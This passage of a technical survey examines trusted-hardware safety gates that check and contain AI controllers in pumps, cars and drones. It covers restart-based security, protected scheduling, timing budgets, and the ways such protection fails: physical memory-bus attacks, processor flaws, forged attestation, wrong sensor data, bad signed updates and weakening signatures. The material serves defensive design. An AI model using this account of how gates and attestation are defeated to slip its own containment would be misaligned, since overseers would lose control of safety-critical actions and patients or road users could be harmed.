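*GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) describes two earlier designs that address this with an authenticated watchdog. The device must periodically run a trusted program unless a trusted controller sends explicit permission to postpone it. One design uses a separate processor and the other uses TrustZone. Both run the trusted code first after a restart, but a restart caused by a lost network connection would itself be dangerous in a fast-moving machine. *ACFA* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) offers an optional halt when a device's security reports never reach the computer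 that checks them. Like Sharma's halt on lapsed attestation, this suits only machines that are safe when halted.

### Restarting before harm becomes possible

Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, restart a healthy-looking computer on purpose. Their method uses the fact that even an intruder with full control needs time to push a physical machine into danger. It works in a cycle:

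1. The computer restarts and loads its original software from read-only memory. Network and debugging connections stay off.
2. During this short trusted interval, a fallback controller runs the machine while another program calculates how soon the next restart must come.
3. The computer sends that time to a small separate microcontroller, which accepts one value per restart and ignores any later ones.
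4. The connections and the main controller switch on. When the time is up, the microcontroller restarts the computer, whatever the main software is doing.

The calculation assumes the worst possible commands from the end of the trusted interval until the next restart is complete. The machine must stay within its safety limits throughout that period, and the fallback must then be able to bring it into the recoverable set without exceeding those limits. If no restart time satisfies these conditions, the trusted interval continues and the fallback moves the machine further from danger.

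Abdi and colleagues tested the method on a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse heating system. The helicopter needed a restart at least every 1.23 seconds, and each reboot took 0.39 seconds. Its main controller was available 64.3% of the time on a weighted average. The heating system could go up to 6,235 seconds (about an hour and 44 minutes) between restarts, and its controller was available 99.9% of the time. In the hardest helicopter test, an attack switched off the fans as soon as each trusted interval ended. The helicopter made no progress, but it never hit the surface below it.

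A car is closer to the helicopter. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If an intruder steers hard enough to accelerate the car sideways at 6 m/s², it leaves the lane in 0.53 seconds. A 0.39-second reboot would leave the main controller only 0.14 seconds per cycle, before allowing for the time needed to stop the sideways motion.

An insulin pump seems more like the warehouse because glucose changes slowly, but injected insulin cannot be removed. The earlier patient's glucose will settle at 100 mg/dL and falls by 40 for each extra unit, so another 0.75 units would bring it to the limit of 70. A motor that can deliver 1.5 units a minute would do that in 30 seconds. The restart interval therefore depends on the motor's speed, and a slower motor would make the method much more practical.

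The guarantee assumes that the sensors and actuators work correctly, that the restart timer hasn't been compromised, and that intruders can enter only through external connections. It also covers an AI that behaves badly without an intruder, provided the AI stays off during the trusted interval. Restarting doesn't repair the weakness that let an intruder in, so the same attack may succeed again seconds later.

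### GAROTA: tying an event to trusted code

Aliaj and colleagues call most roots of trust "passive" because they can prove that a device performed an action but can't make it perform one, since malware on the device can ignore the request. (This sense of "passive" is unrelated to passive safe states.) GAROTA is an active root of trust, which links a hardware event to the execution of a protected function.

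In one example, a protected function sounds an alarm when a temperature sensor's reading crosses a threshold. The sensor sends an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor leave its current work and jump to the function. A small circuit monitors the processor's memory accesses and interrupt settings. If untrusted software tries to disable interrupts, redirect this one or change the function, the circuit resets the chip. It also resets the chip if anything interrupts the function before it finishes. After a reset, the function runs before any untrusted application.

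The central guarantee is a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

G(trigger → F(start))

G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". Whenever the trigger occurs, the protected function will eventually start. This is a liveness property with no deadline. For a brake, engineers need a stronger guarantee that a trigger at time t leads to braking by t + d, where d is the longest safe delay. The delay on a small chip may be very short, but engineers have to establish its limit separately.

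The researchers built GAROTA on a low-power microcontroller design, using a reprogrammable chip. It added 2.3% to the logic units and 4.8% to the registers, reserved 2 kilobytes of program memory, and caused no noticeable slowdown. This overhead is small, but a manufacturer would have to add the circuit to its chips. The researchers also verified the circuit's rules by computer. Their proof covers when the function starts and whether anything interferes with it, but the function itself may still contain a mistake. The function also shares a processor with the untrusted software, so a hardware fault that stops the processor stops both.

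### RT-TEE: scheduling from the protected side

An alarm needs only one response to one event, but a car coming to a stop must adjust its brakes and steering many times a second. RT-TEE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reserves processor time on the protected side for such repeated adjustments. Its trusted top-level scheduler divides the processor's time between the protected side and the ordinary operating system, which can schedule its own tasks only within its share.

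Even with processor time, a program can't apply the brakes if another program occupies the connection to them, so RT-TEE also checks device access. One monitor limits which devices and settings a program can reach, and another limits how long an untrusted task can hold a device. The design requires hardware that can isolate these resources, a secure timer that interrupts untrusted software, and a clock that nobody can alter.

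*Demo* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that halves the processor's speed while a drone is calculating its position, without forging a command or stopping a program. The critical task still gets its usual share of processor time, but that is no longer enough to finish the work. In a simulator using recorded flight data, the position error on an ordinary TEE grew to more than 3 metres, enough for the drone to hit factory machinery. RT-TEE rejected the change of speed, and the error stayed small.

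The demonstration gives position errors, not timing overheads, so it doesn't show how much capacity a designer must set aside. The RT-TEE researchers also built prototypes on two classes of Arm processor and tested the system on a real quadcopter and on simulated vehicles. Other projects use a similar division. *Keeping safety-critical programs alive when Linux isn't able to*, a talk at the open-source software conference FOSDEM, describes adding a real-time scheduler to OP-TEE, a widely used operating system for TrustZone. Andersson, Klein and colleagues split each task into an untrusted part, which can use a full operating system, and a trusted part, which a separate scheduler runs.

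### Ringmaster: using Linux without waiting for it

Protected programs often need a network connection or a place to store logs. Moving the software that provides these services into the TEE would make the TEE enormous. If the programs use Linux's services instead, they normally have to wait for each call to return, so a compromised Linux could block them indefinitely.

Habeeb and Chen's Ringmaster uses queues in shared memory instead. The protected program places a request in one queue, continues its work and later checks another queue for the answer. A small trusted operating system schedules both the protected programs and Linux, giving each a budget of processor time. It also controls the safety-critical devices, so Linux can block a log file from being sent but can't delay a command to the flight controller.

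In one test, a program must send a valid message within time T and needs T/2 to check and send it. If Linux supplies a message in the first half of that time, the program can check and send it. Otherwise, the program still has time to send a backup. For a car with T = 100 ms, the gate would wait at most 50 ms for a new path before using its fallback. At 30 m/s, the car would travel 1.5 metres in that time.

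They also flew a small drone whose path planner had to steer around an obstacle that appeared late in its lidar data. Killing the planner made the drone fail the test without Ringmaster, but with Ringmaster, the researchers couldn't make it fail by exhausting system resources or even by crashing Linux. A separate autopilot kept the drone level throughout, so the experiment tested only obstacle avoidance.

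Ringmaster reduced file and network throughput by 0 to 3%. Single requests took on average 1.2 to 3.5 times as long as in ordinary Linux. These benchmarks gave the protected program its own processor core, which a cheap device may not be able to spare. Ringmaster is still a prototype. Its protection depends on its own code and the hardware being correct, and the protected program still needs a safe response when the network or a file is unavailable.

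### The time budget of a check

A gate can receive guaranteed processor time and still take too long. If a control cycle lasts D, the ordinary calculation takes C and each check takes s, the number of checks n must satisfy

C + ns ≤ D

In their 2023 study of selective checking, Hasan and Mohan measured how long it takes to switch into and out of the TEE. On a simulated microcontroller, each switch took about 2 ms, so a task with a 20 ms cycle and 10 ms of ordinary work has time for five checks. On a Raspberry Pi running Linux and OP-TEE, each switch took about 66 ms. Three checks use 198 ms of a 200 ms cycle, so the rover couldn't check all four of its commands on time.

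The system checks a random subset of commands, using probabilities from a game-theory model of a defender and an attacker. Designers can give important commands more weight. In tests, the system checked no more than half the commands, which let every task meet its deadline and reduced processor load by 30 to 47% compared with checking all of them.

Selective checking lets some false commands reach the motor. Checking every command would have caught an attack within one cycle. Selective checking took an average of one to three cycles, depending on the machine, and the slowest 1% of detections took at least 3 to 12. The syringe pump, which checked three of its seven commands, averaged two cycles, but its slowest 1% took at least eight. If each cycle lasts 300 ms, eight cycles are 2.4 seconds, during which the pump may inject extra fluid. Hasan and Mohan consider such delays acceptable for many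 real-time systems, but a drug pump should run slowly enough to check every command.

The overhead also seems avoidable. Four switches at 66 ms each take 264 ms, very close to the 261 ms that the rover's task took with every check, so switching accounted for nearly all the time. If the controller can prepare all four commands before sending any, one switch could cover them all. The brake gate that Longari and colleagues built entered and left its TEE in 12 microseconds, over 5,000 times faster. Hasan and Mohan attribute much of their delay to additional software steps in Linux and OP-TEE. Selective checking is a workaround for slow switching, so better software or a different chip may make it unnecessary.

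Long security operations are harder to schedule. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2026) examines microcontrollers on which the control software runs outside the TEE and keeps time by counting regular interrupts. Attestation blocks those interrupts, because malware could otherwise pause the measurement and move itself into memory that the device has already checked. The hardware can record only one interrupt during that time, so if k were due, the software's clock misses k − 1 of them.

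With an interrupt every 0.1 ms, the clock lost 0.20 to 0.24 seconds during one attestation and about 2.9 seconds during the installation of a software patch. The researchers' remedy measures the elapsed time on the secure side, then corrects the clock and releases any overdue tasks, without changes to the real-time operating system. But correcting the clock doesn't recover the time when the control software couldn't run. The measurements come from different devices, so the distances below only illustrate the scale.

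| Operation | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Complete brake check in CyFence, with a precomputed table | 27 microseconds | Less than 1 mm |
| One switch with Linux and OP-TEE | 66 ms | 2 m |
| Attestation of 256 kilobytes | About 0.24 s | 7 m |
| Reboot of the helicopter controller | 0.39 s | 12 m |
| Installation of a 128-kilobyte patch | About 2.9 s | 87 m |

A car should therefore install patches only when parked. It should also attest its software before a journey, or run the brakes on another processor during attestation. Integrity and availability conflict directly here, because uninterrupted attestation resists tampering but prevents the processor from controlling the car until it finishes.

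### How much to put inside

Guaranteeing that a safe action runs requires protecting the scheduler, the timer, the fallback controller and the software that operates the actuator, as well as the checker. These additional components enlarge the trusted computing base, because a mistake in any of them can defeat the protection.

The danger is greater because TrustZone's usual design gives the trusted operating system access to all memory, both secure and normal. *ReZone* (2022) explains that attackers have combined several flaws to take over that system and then the whole device. It proposes using hardware already on some commercial chips to divide the secure side and restrict what the trusted operating system can access.

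RT-TEE keeps device software small by recording in advance the messages that a device needs and replaying them, instead of including a full driver. Ringmaster's trusted operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million for Linux. The trusted system is still far larger than a stopping-distance check, and Habeeb and Chen rely on testing to make sure that it is correct. A program that uses Ringmaster's full standard library adds another 93,000 lines.

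The safe state largely determines how much has to run inside the trusted hardware. Zhang's group suggests protecting a narrow set of functions, such as braking, releasing the accelerator and perhaps slight steering. Stopping in a straight line needs little else, but stopping within the lane also needs the lane estimate, which may come from a large learned vision system.

Designers could keep that vision system outside the protected hardware by requiring the planner to supply a stopping path with every command. The gate would check and store the path. If the planner then stopped responding, a small protected controller could follow the stored path using wheel speed and steering angle. At 30 m/s the stop takes about five seconds, so a recent path would remain useful on most roads. The car would still need a simple obstacle sensor on the protected side, because a person could step onto the path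 after the planner stopped responding.

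## What trusted hardware cannot guarantee

A gate inside a TEE, even one with a protected clock and scheduler, still depends on conditions that the hardware can't enforce. The gate can fail if an attacker opens the device, the processor has an exploitable flaw, the gate's rules or sensor data are wrong, or an untrustworthy person signs new software. These risks vary by location, so a chip that protects a gate well in a data centre may protect it poorly in a patient's home.

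### Physical access

Cloud companies sell server TEEs as "confidential computing", which is meant to keep a customer's program private and unaltered even if the staff who run the server are dishonest. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that anyone with physical access to a current server can undermine this protection with less than $1,000 of mostly second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at about $170,000. On Intel servers that counted as fully trusted and up to date, the researchers obtained the keys used for attestation, so they could sign a valid statement that an unprotected program was running in a TEE. On AMD servers, they extracted a signing key from a protected program.

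An attacker who steals a gate's attestation key can forge its attestation, so the verifier accepts a counterfeit gate. For example, a brake controller that takes commands only from an attested gate would also take them from the counterfeit.

The chip makers do not dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. In a related notice, Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors.

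The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objects to this reasoning in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to stop. This criticism is fair for a cloud service whose customers want protection from the operator. It has less force for a gate whose main threat is faulty or hostile software, because planning software can't physically tamper with the computer it runs on.

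The attacks have since become cheaper. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a device made from $159 worth of parts that an intruder can install in minutes. The attack also requires control of the server's software. On Intel servers, the researchers could again forge attestation. The paper lists dishonest employees, tampering during delivery and government-compelled access as ways an attacker might reach the machine. Intel and AMD again called the attack out of scope, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

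### From servers to pumps and cars

These results do not apply directly to an insulin pump. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that laptop and phone owners need not worry, because the weakness comes from the way servers encrypt very large amounts of memory. Many microcontrollers keep their program and data on the same chip as the processor, so an attacker has no separate memory to reach.

TrustZone does not, by itself, encrypt memory outside the chip, so a car computer with TrustZone and external memory may be easier to attack than a server once someone has opened the case. Small chips also have their own physical weaknesses, such as a debugging connection that the manufacturer forgot to disable.

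Field devices are also far more exposed to tampering by the people who hold them. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured how often people tamper with gates.

| Place | Who could open the device unobserved | How well the premise of no tampering holds |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's home | The patient and the household | Poorly, since the holder has the device all day and may want to change it |
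| Hospital | Staff, contractors, some visitors | Fairly well, since others use and inspect the equipment |
| Private car | The owner, mechanics, thieves | Poorly, since the owner has years and can hire help |
| Data centre | The operator's staff and suppliers | Well against outsiders, poorly against the operator |

The patients who built their own insulin controllers had an understandable reason to get around the manufacturer's limits. However, a patient who wants more insulin than the gate allows doesn't need to attack a chip, because using an insulin pen is much easier. Patients who tamper with their own pumps mostly endanger themselves, but a car owner who disables a speed limit also endangers other people.

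Breaking into one device is more dangerous if it exposes a secret that all the others share. Chuang and colleagues studied Secret, a blockchain network in which every participating server held the same master key. By extracting a key from one server's TEE, they could obtain the master key and read the whole network's confidential data. Likewise, if a manufacturer put the same key in 100,000 pumps, a thief who extracted it from one could impersonate any of them. With a separate key in each pump, the thief could impersonate only the stolen one. Separate keys add little cost at the factory but are very hard to introduce later.

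Data centres can also address this by proving where a machine is. *Mind the Gap* describes an attestation protocol with two roots of trust, one from the chip manufacturer and one from the data-centre operator. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests having an independent party certify the location and adding sensors that detect intrusion, and gives Apple as an example. Proof of location does not help with a pump, because knowing that it is in the patient's home does not show who has opened it. A pump needs a case that shows if it has been opened, and physical limits on what its motor can do.

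### Flaws in the processor

An attacker without physical access to the machine may still defeat a TEE through a mistake in the processor's design. On January 15, 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, disclosed a flaw in several generations of AMD processors. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) reports that someone who already controls the host computer can use the flaw to change how a protected program runs, skip its password checks and eventually take it over, even though the program's memory remains encrypted.

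AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw's severity as low on one version of the standard scale and medium on a newer one. The ratings are modest partly because the attacker first needs administrator control. That requirement is not reassuring for a gate, which needs the TEE to protect it when an attacker controls the surrounding software.

Researchers have disclosed other attacks besides StackWarp. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation on AMD servers without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time. Two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, followed in November, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, and Mior can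 also forge attestation. All four attacks apply to server processors and related embedded processors. They would matter to a hospital that ran Sharma's dosing gate on such a server, but they don't directly affect a microcontroller in a pump.

Manufacturers can patch many of these flaws, but the patches reach embedded chips later than servers. AMD released its first StackWarp fix for servers on June 30, 2025, more than six months before the public disclosure. The first fixes for embedded chips came four months later, on October 31. AMD also offered the fix as a complete firmware package, but for two embedded families that package was not ready until February 2, 2026, after the disclosure. The Hacker News reports that embedded fixes for Mior and Skyfall are also promised later than the server fixes.

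After the chip maker releases a fix, the device manufacturer has to build it into its own software, test it and distribute it, and then someone has to install it. In the United States, the FDA generally does not require a new review for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity, but the manufacturer still has to show that the device works afterwards. Even a small slowdown can matter. The neural network on the laboratory pendulum took up to 3.976 ms of a 4 ms cycle, so a patch that slowed it by 1% would make its slowest runs miss the deadline.

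A simple model shows how these delays add up. If relevant flaws become public at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each stays open on the device for T years, the share of time with at least one known, open flaw is

1 − e^(−λT)

If one such flaw appears every two years on average (λ = 0.5, an invented rate) and each patch takes a month to install, the device is exposed about 4% of the time. If patches take six months, it is exposed about 22% of the time. The exposure can become permanent once support ends, and Intel warns that products past a certain date may receive no more security updates. If a ventilator serves for 12 years but its processor gets patches for only seven, there is a 92% chance that at least one flaw appears in the last five years and is never patched. Even with one flaw every five years, the chance would be 63%.

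The assumption that the processor is sound is most reasonable in a data centre, where the operator can patch thousands of servers centrally. AMD's attestation shows whether a server has the StackWarp fix, so a verifier can refuse one that doesn't. The same strictness would be dangerous on a road or at a bedside. A car whose brakes rejected every command from an unpatched gate would need another way to stop, and a patient who needs a ventilator can't go without it until a technician arrives.

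Hospitals come second if they have staff who track updates, although they can't take every device out of use at once. Owners of private cars and home devices have to install updates themselves unless the manufacturer can do it remotely. A designer can also avoid some flaws by leaving out the feature that contains them. For example, StackWarp affects a processor only when two programs can share a core at the same time, so switching off that sharing removes the exposure but slows the processor somewhat. A gate on its own simple microcontroller doesn't share a core with the planner.

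### An intact gate that approves a harmful dose

If nobody has opened the pump and its processor has no flaw, attestation correctly identifies the code and the rule file that the processor loaded. It gives no evidence that the code is correct, the rules are complete or the sensor's readings are accurate.

The following case is hypothetical. A patient's true glucose is 160 mg/dL, but a faulty sensor reports 220. One unit of insulin is still active, and each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40. The learned model aims for 100, so it proposes 2 more units. The gate runs in a TEE and makes four checks:

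| Check | Result | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| The code and rules match the approved hash | Pass | They do match |
| The reading is less than 10 minutes old | Pass | It is recent but 60 mg/dL too high |
| Insulin on board stays at or below 5 units | Pass, at 3 units | It is 3 units |
| Glucose will not fall below 70 mg/dL | Pass, since 220 − 3 × 40 = 100 | It will fall to 160 − 3 × 40 = 40 |

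The pump delivers the dose, although the correct dose for the true reading was half a unit. The patient's glucose falls to 40, which can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. Every part of the trusted hardware worked, and the log contains a signed record that an approved gate checked the dose and passed it as safe. Sharma therefore calls for a further layer that analyses the meaning of high-stakes actions.

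A sensor with its own signing key would not prevent this overdose. The signature would show that the reading came from the patient's sensor and that nobody altered it on the way. That helps against an intruder who sends false readings by radio, but here the measurement itself is wrong, so the sensor would sign the wrong number.

A better rule could have helped. If the designers allow for a sensor error of up to e, the gate can judge the dose under the worst reading that is still plausible:

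reading − e − 40 × (active insulin + new dose) ≥ 70

With e = 60, the largest dose that passes is 1.25 units. True glucose would then fall to 70, the lowest acceptable value, instead of 40. If the sensor was right, the patient would end at 130 instead of 100, which is slightly worse. This is pessimistic gating applied to a measurement, and as usual, the difficulty is choosing e. A sensor that is coming loose can be wrong by much more than 60, and a margin wide enough for that would block nearly every dose.

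The 5-unit cap limits the damage regardless of the reading, but here it still allows a fall of up to 200 mg/dL, which is far too much for this patient. A finger-prick test would catch the error if someone did one before a large dose. Designers therefore have to combine a moderate margin with a second source of evidence for the doses that could do the most harm.

How often the sensor premise holds depends on who is nearby to notice when it fails. A patient at home may be asleep. In an operating theatre, staff have other monitors and can send blood to a laboratory. A car carries several kinds of sensor, but fog or glare may degrade more than one at once. A gate in a data centre is in the weakest position because it usually gets a patient's weight or blood results from records somebody else entered, and it has no instrument to check them.

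Mistakes in the rules get past attestation in the same way. If an engineer types a cap of 50 units instead of 5 and the manufacturer signs the file, every pump will load it and correctly attest that it has the approved rules. Tandem's pump software that could miscalculate the glucose trend was also genuine. Once someone has found such a fault, attestation can help by showing which devices have the faulty version and whether the corrected one has replaced it. That makes a recall faster and more complete, but it doesn't protect patients before the fault is found.

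### Keys, suppliers and signed updates

Most gates need updates so that manufacturers can correct mistakes like these. But the same update mechanism can also replace the gate, and secure boot accepts any program with a valid signature. Whoever controls the signing key can therefore control every device that accepts its signatures. A bad update could be signed by a thief who copied the key, a dishonest employee, or an engineer who signs the wrong file by mistake.

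The update can also come from a supplier several steps up the supply chain. According to The Next Web, AMD removed memory encryption from its consumer Ryzen processors through a routine firmware update. The update was authentic, but it had no release note, and Windows users had no way to detect the change. AMD had never formally advertised the feature on those chips, though its engineers had confirmed that it worked and some users relied on it. A device manufacturer can protect itself by using only features that the supplier has promised in writing, and by testing after each update that they still work.

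Requiring several people to sign, as Wang and colleagues allow in *Governable AI*, protects against one thief or one dishonest employee. It is less useful against a mistake that all of them overlook. A staged release helps catch mistakes if the faults they cause are common enough. If a manufacturer first sends an update to 1,000 pumps, a fault that affects one pump in 100 will almost certainly appear. A fault that affects one pump in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing, in which case the manufacturer will send the faulty update to everyone.

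This premise depends more on the manufacturer than on where the device is. A hospital or data centre may test an update on a few machines before installing it on the rest, but patients and car owners usually have to accept what the manufacturer sends. Refusing all updates would be worse, since known flaws would remain unfixed.

### Signatures that weaken with age

Even a well-guarded key protects a device only as long as nobody can forge signatures without it. Signature methods rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind most of today's methods. Nobody has built one yet, but the US standards agency NIST has been choosing "post-quantum" replacements designed to resist such a machine.

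AI is now finding weaknesses in such methods. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, one of NIST's candidates for new digital signatures. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest key size, the attack reduces the work of recovering the secret key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would now need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of its appeal. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on July 29 (The Hacker News, 2026).

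No pump or car was at risk, because HAWK was only a candidate and nobody had deployed it. The standards process exposed the weakness before anyone depended on HAWK, as it is meant to. Still, HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and a device may have to rely on its signature method for much longer than that. Older methods may be more robust. In the same project, the model sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, by a factor of 200 to 800. That attack is still completely impractical and covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds, so AES itself remains unbroken.

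By early December, concern had spread to methods in use. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two standards NIST has adopted, including the signature standard ML-DSA. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found the attack falls far short of breaking either standard at the key sizes in use, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to post-quantum methods.

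The NSA's reasons apparently include discoveries that remain secret. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* says the company understands there has been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system, and that it does not require a quantum computer. Mozilla assumes well-resourced states could now break that system for selected targets, but it does not think the signatures on its own software updates are at immediate risk. US agencies stated jointly that the advances pose no immediate and widespread threat. A national intelligence service is also unlikely to attack most insulin pumps, though a fleet of driverless cars might be a more attractive target.

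This is a hardware problem because the chip permanently stores the first program in secure boot and usually the public key or a hash of it. The NSA singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust as difficult to update during a device's life, and warned of "costly hardware replacement", according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Eurasia Review's *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* (2026) makes the same point about electricity substations, where engineers may be able to replace the software but not the mechanism that determines which software the equipment accepts.

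If a chip's method of checking signatures is fixed and someone learns to forge them, the chip will accept malicious software as genuine, and no update can fix the check. A car sold in December 2026 that lasts 15 years will still be on the road in 2041. US government agencies should finish replacing the old methods by 2035, as should large British organisations under guidance described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Those deadlines do not bind makers of cars or medical devices. The NSA's own warning covers systems for intelligence, the military and classified data, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

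An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once the encryption method is broken. Signatures avoid this problem if the manufacturer replaces the signing method before anyone can forge them. This helps a gate, because its rules need not be secret, but only if the device has enough memory and processing power for the new method.

One precaution is to require two signatures based on different mathematics, such as an established method and a post-quantum one. The device must require both to be valid, because if either were enough, an attacker would need to break only the weaker one. Two signatures take more storage and slow start-up, which is a bigger problem for a small implant than for a car.

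Data centres are the least vulnerable to this kind of ageing because their operators replace servers every few years anyway. Private cars are the most vulnerable of the four because they last a long time and often have a permanent network connection through which a forged update could arrive. Hospital equipment also lasts a long time but can sit on an isolated network. Home insulin pumps fall in between, since most patients replace them after several years.

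### Why several layers still help

The best argument for using a TEE despite these limits is that the known attacks on it require much more than an attack on an unprotected gate does. An intruder who takes over Linux remotely can rewrite a gate that runs as an ordinary Linux program. If the gate runs in a TEE, the intruder also needs an unpatched processor flaw, physical access to the machine or the manufacturer's signing key.

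Suppose that an intruder has a 2% chance each year of taking control of a car's main operating system, and that one in 20 intruders who do so can also defeat the TEE. The yearly chance of losing the gate is then 0.1%, compared with 2% without the TEE. But an intruder skilled enough to take over the operating system may well be able to defeat the TEE too. If half of them can, the chance rises to 1%.

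AI could push the figure in that direction. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company tested it on, including several widely used cryptographic libraries. Those vulnerabilities were programming errors, which are probably also a greater danger to a gate than mathematical breakthroughs. Even a flawless signature method won't protect a gate if a bug in the program that checks signatures lets a forged one through.

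Layers of protection are more useful when they fail for different reasons. For example, an attacker can't use a stolen signing key to change the gearing of a pump's motor. If the motor can deliver at most 0.1 units a minute, even malicious software needs 20 minutes to inject 2 units, which gives the patient time to respond to an alarm from a separate glucose monitor. However, a legitimate 10-unit dose for a large meal then takes 100 minutes. A faster motor with an independent hourly limit would be a reasonable compromise.

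Chip makers sometimes add protections beyond what they promise. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit only with physical access. AMD considered the flaw outside the scope of its protection but still released fixes.

A TEE also reduces the number of possible failures, so engineers can choose a specific measure for each one that remains. The table includes late or missing execution, which integrity protection alone does not prevent.

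| Failure | Does a TEE help? | Other measure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile software alters the gate | Yes, this is its main purpose | Prompt patches, no second path to the actuator |
| Someone opens the device | Slightly, depending on the chip | Tamper detection, a separate key for each device |
| The processor has a flaw | No, the flaw can defeat the TEE | Long-term patches, a separate simple processor for the gate |
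| The gate's code or rules are wrong | No, though attestation shows which devices have the faulty version | Testing, formal verification, independent physical limits |
| A sensor reports a false value | Only if software altered the value inside the chip | A second source of evidence, a margin for sensor error, a cap on the total dose |
| An authorised update is harmful | No, the signature is valid | Several signers, staged release, a tested way to restore the previous version |
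| Someone can forge signatures | No, the device accepts the forgery | Two signatures with different mathematics, replaceable methods |
| The gate or fallback runs too late | Not by itself | A protected timer and scheduler, a watchdog, an independent fallback |
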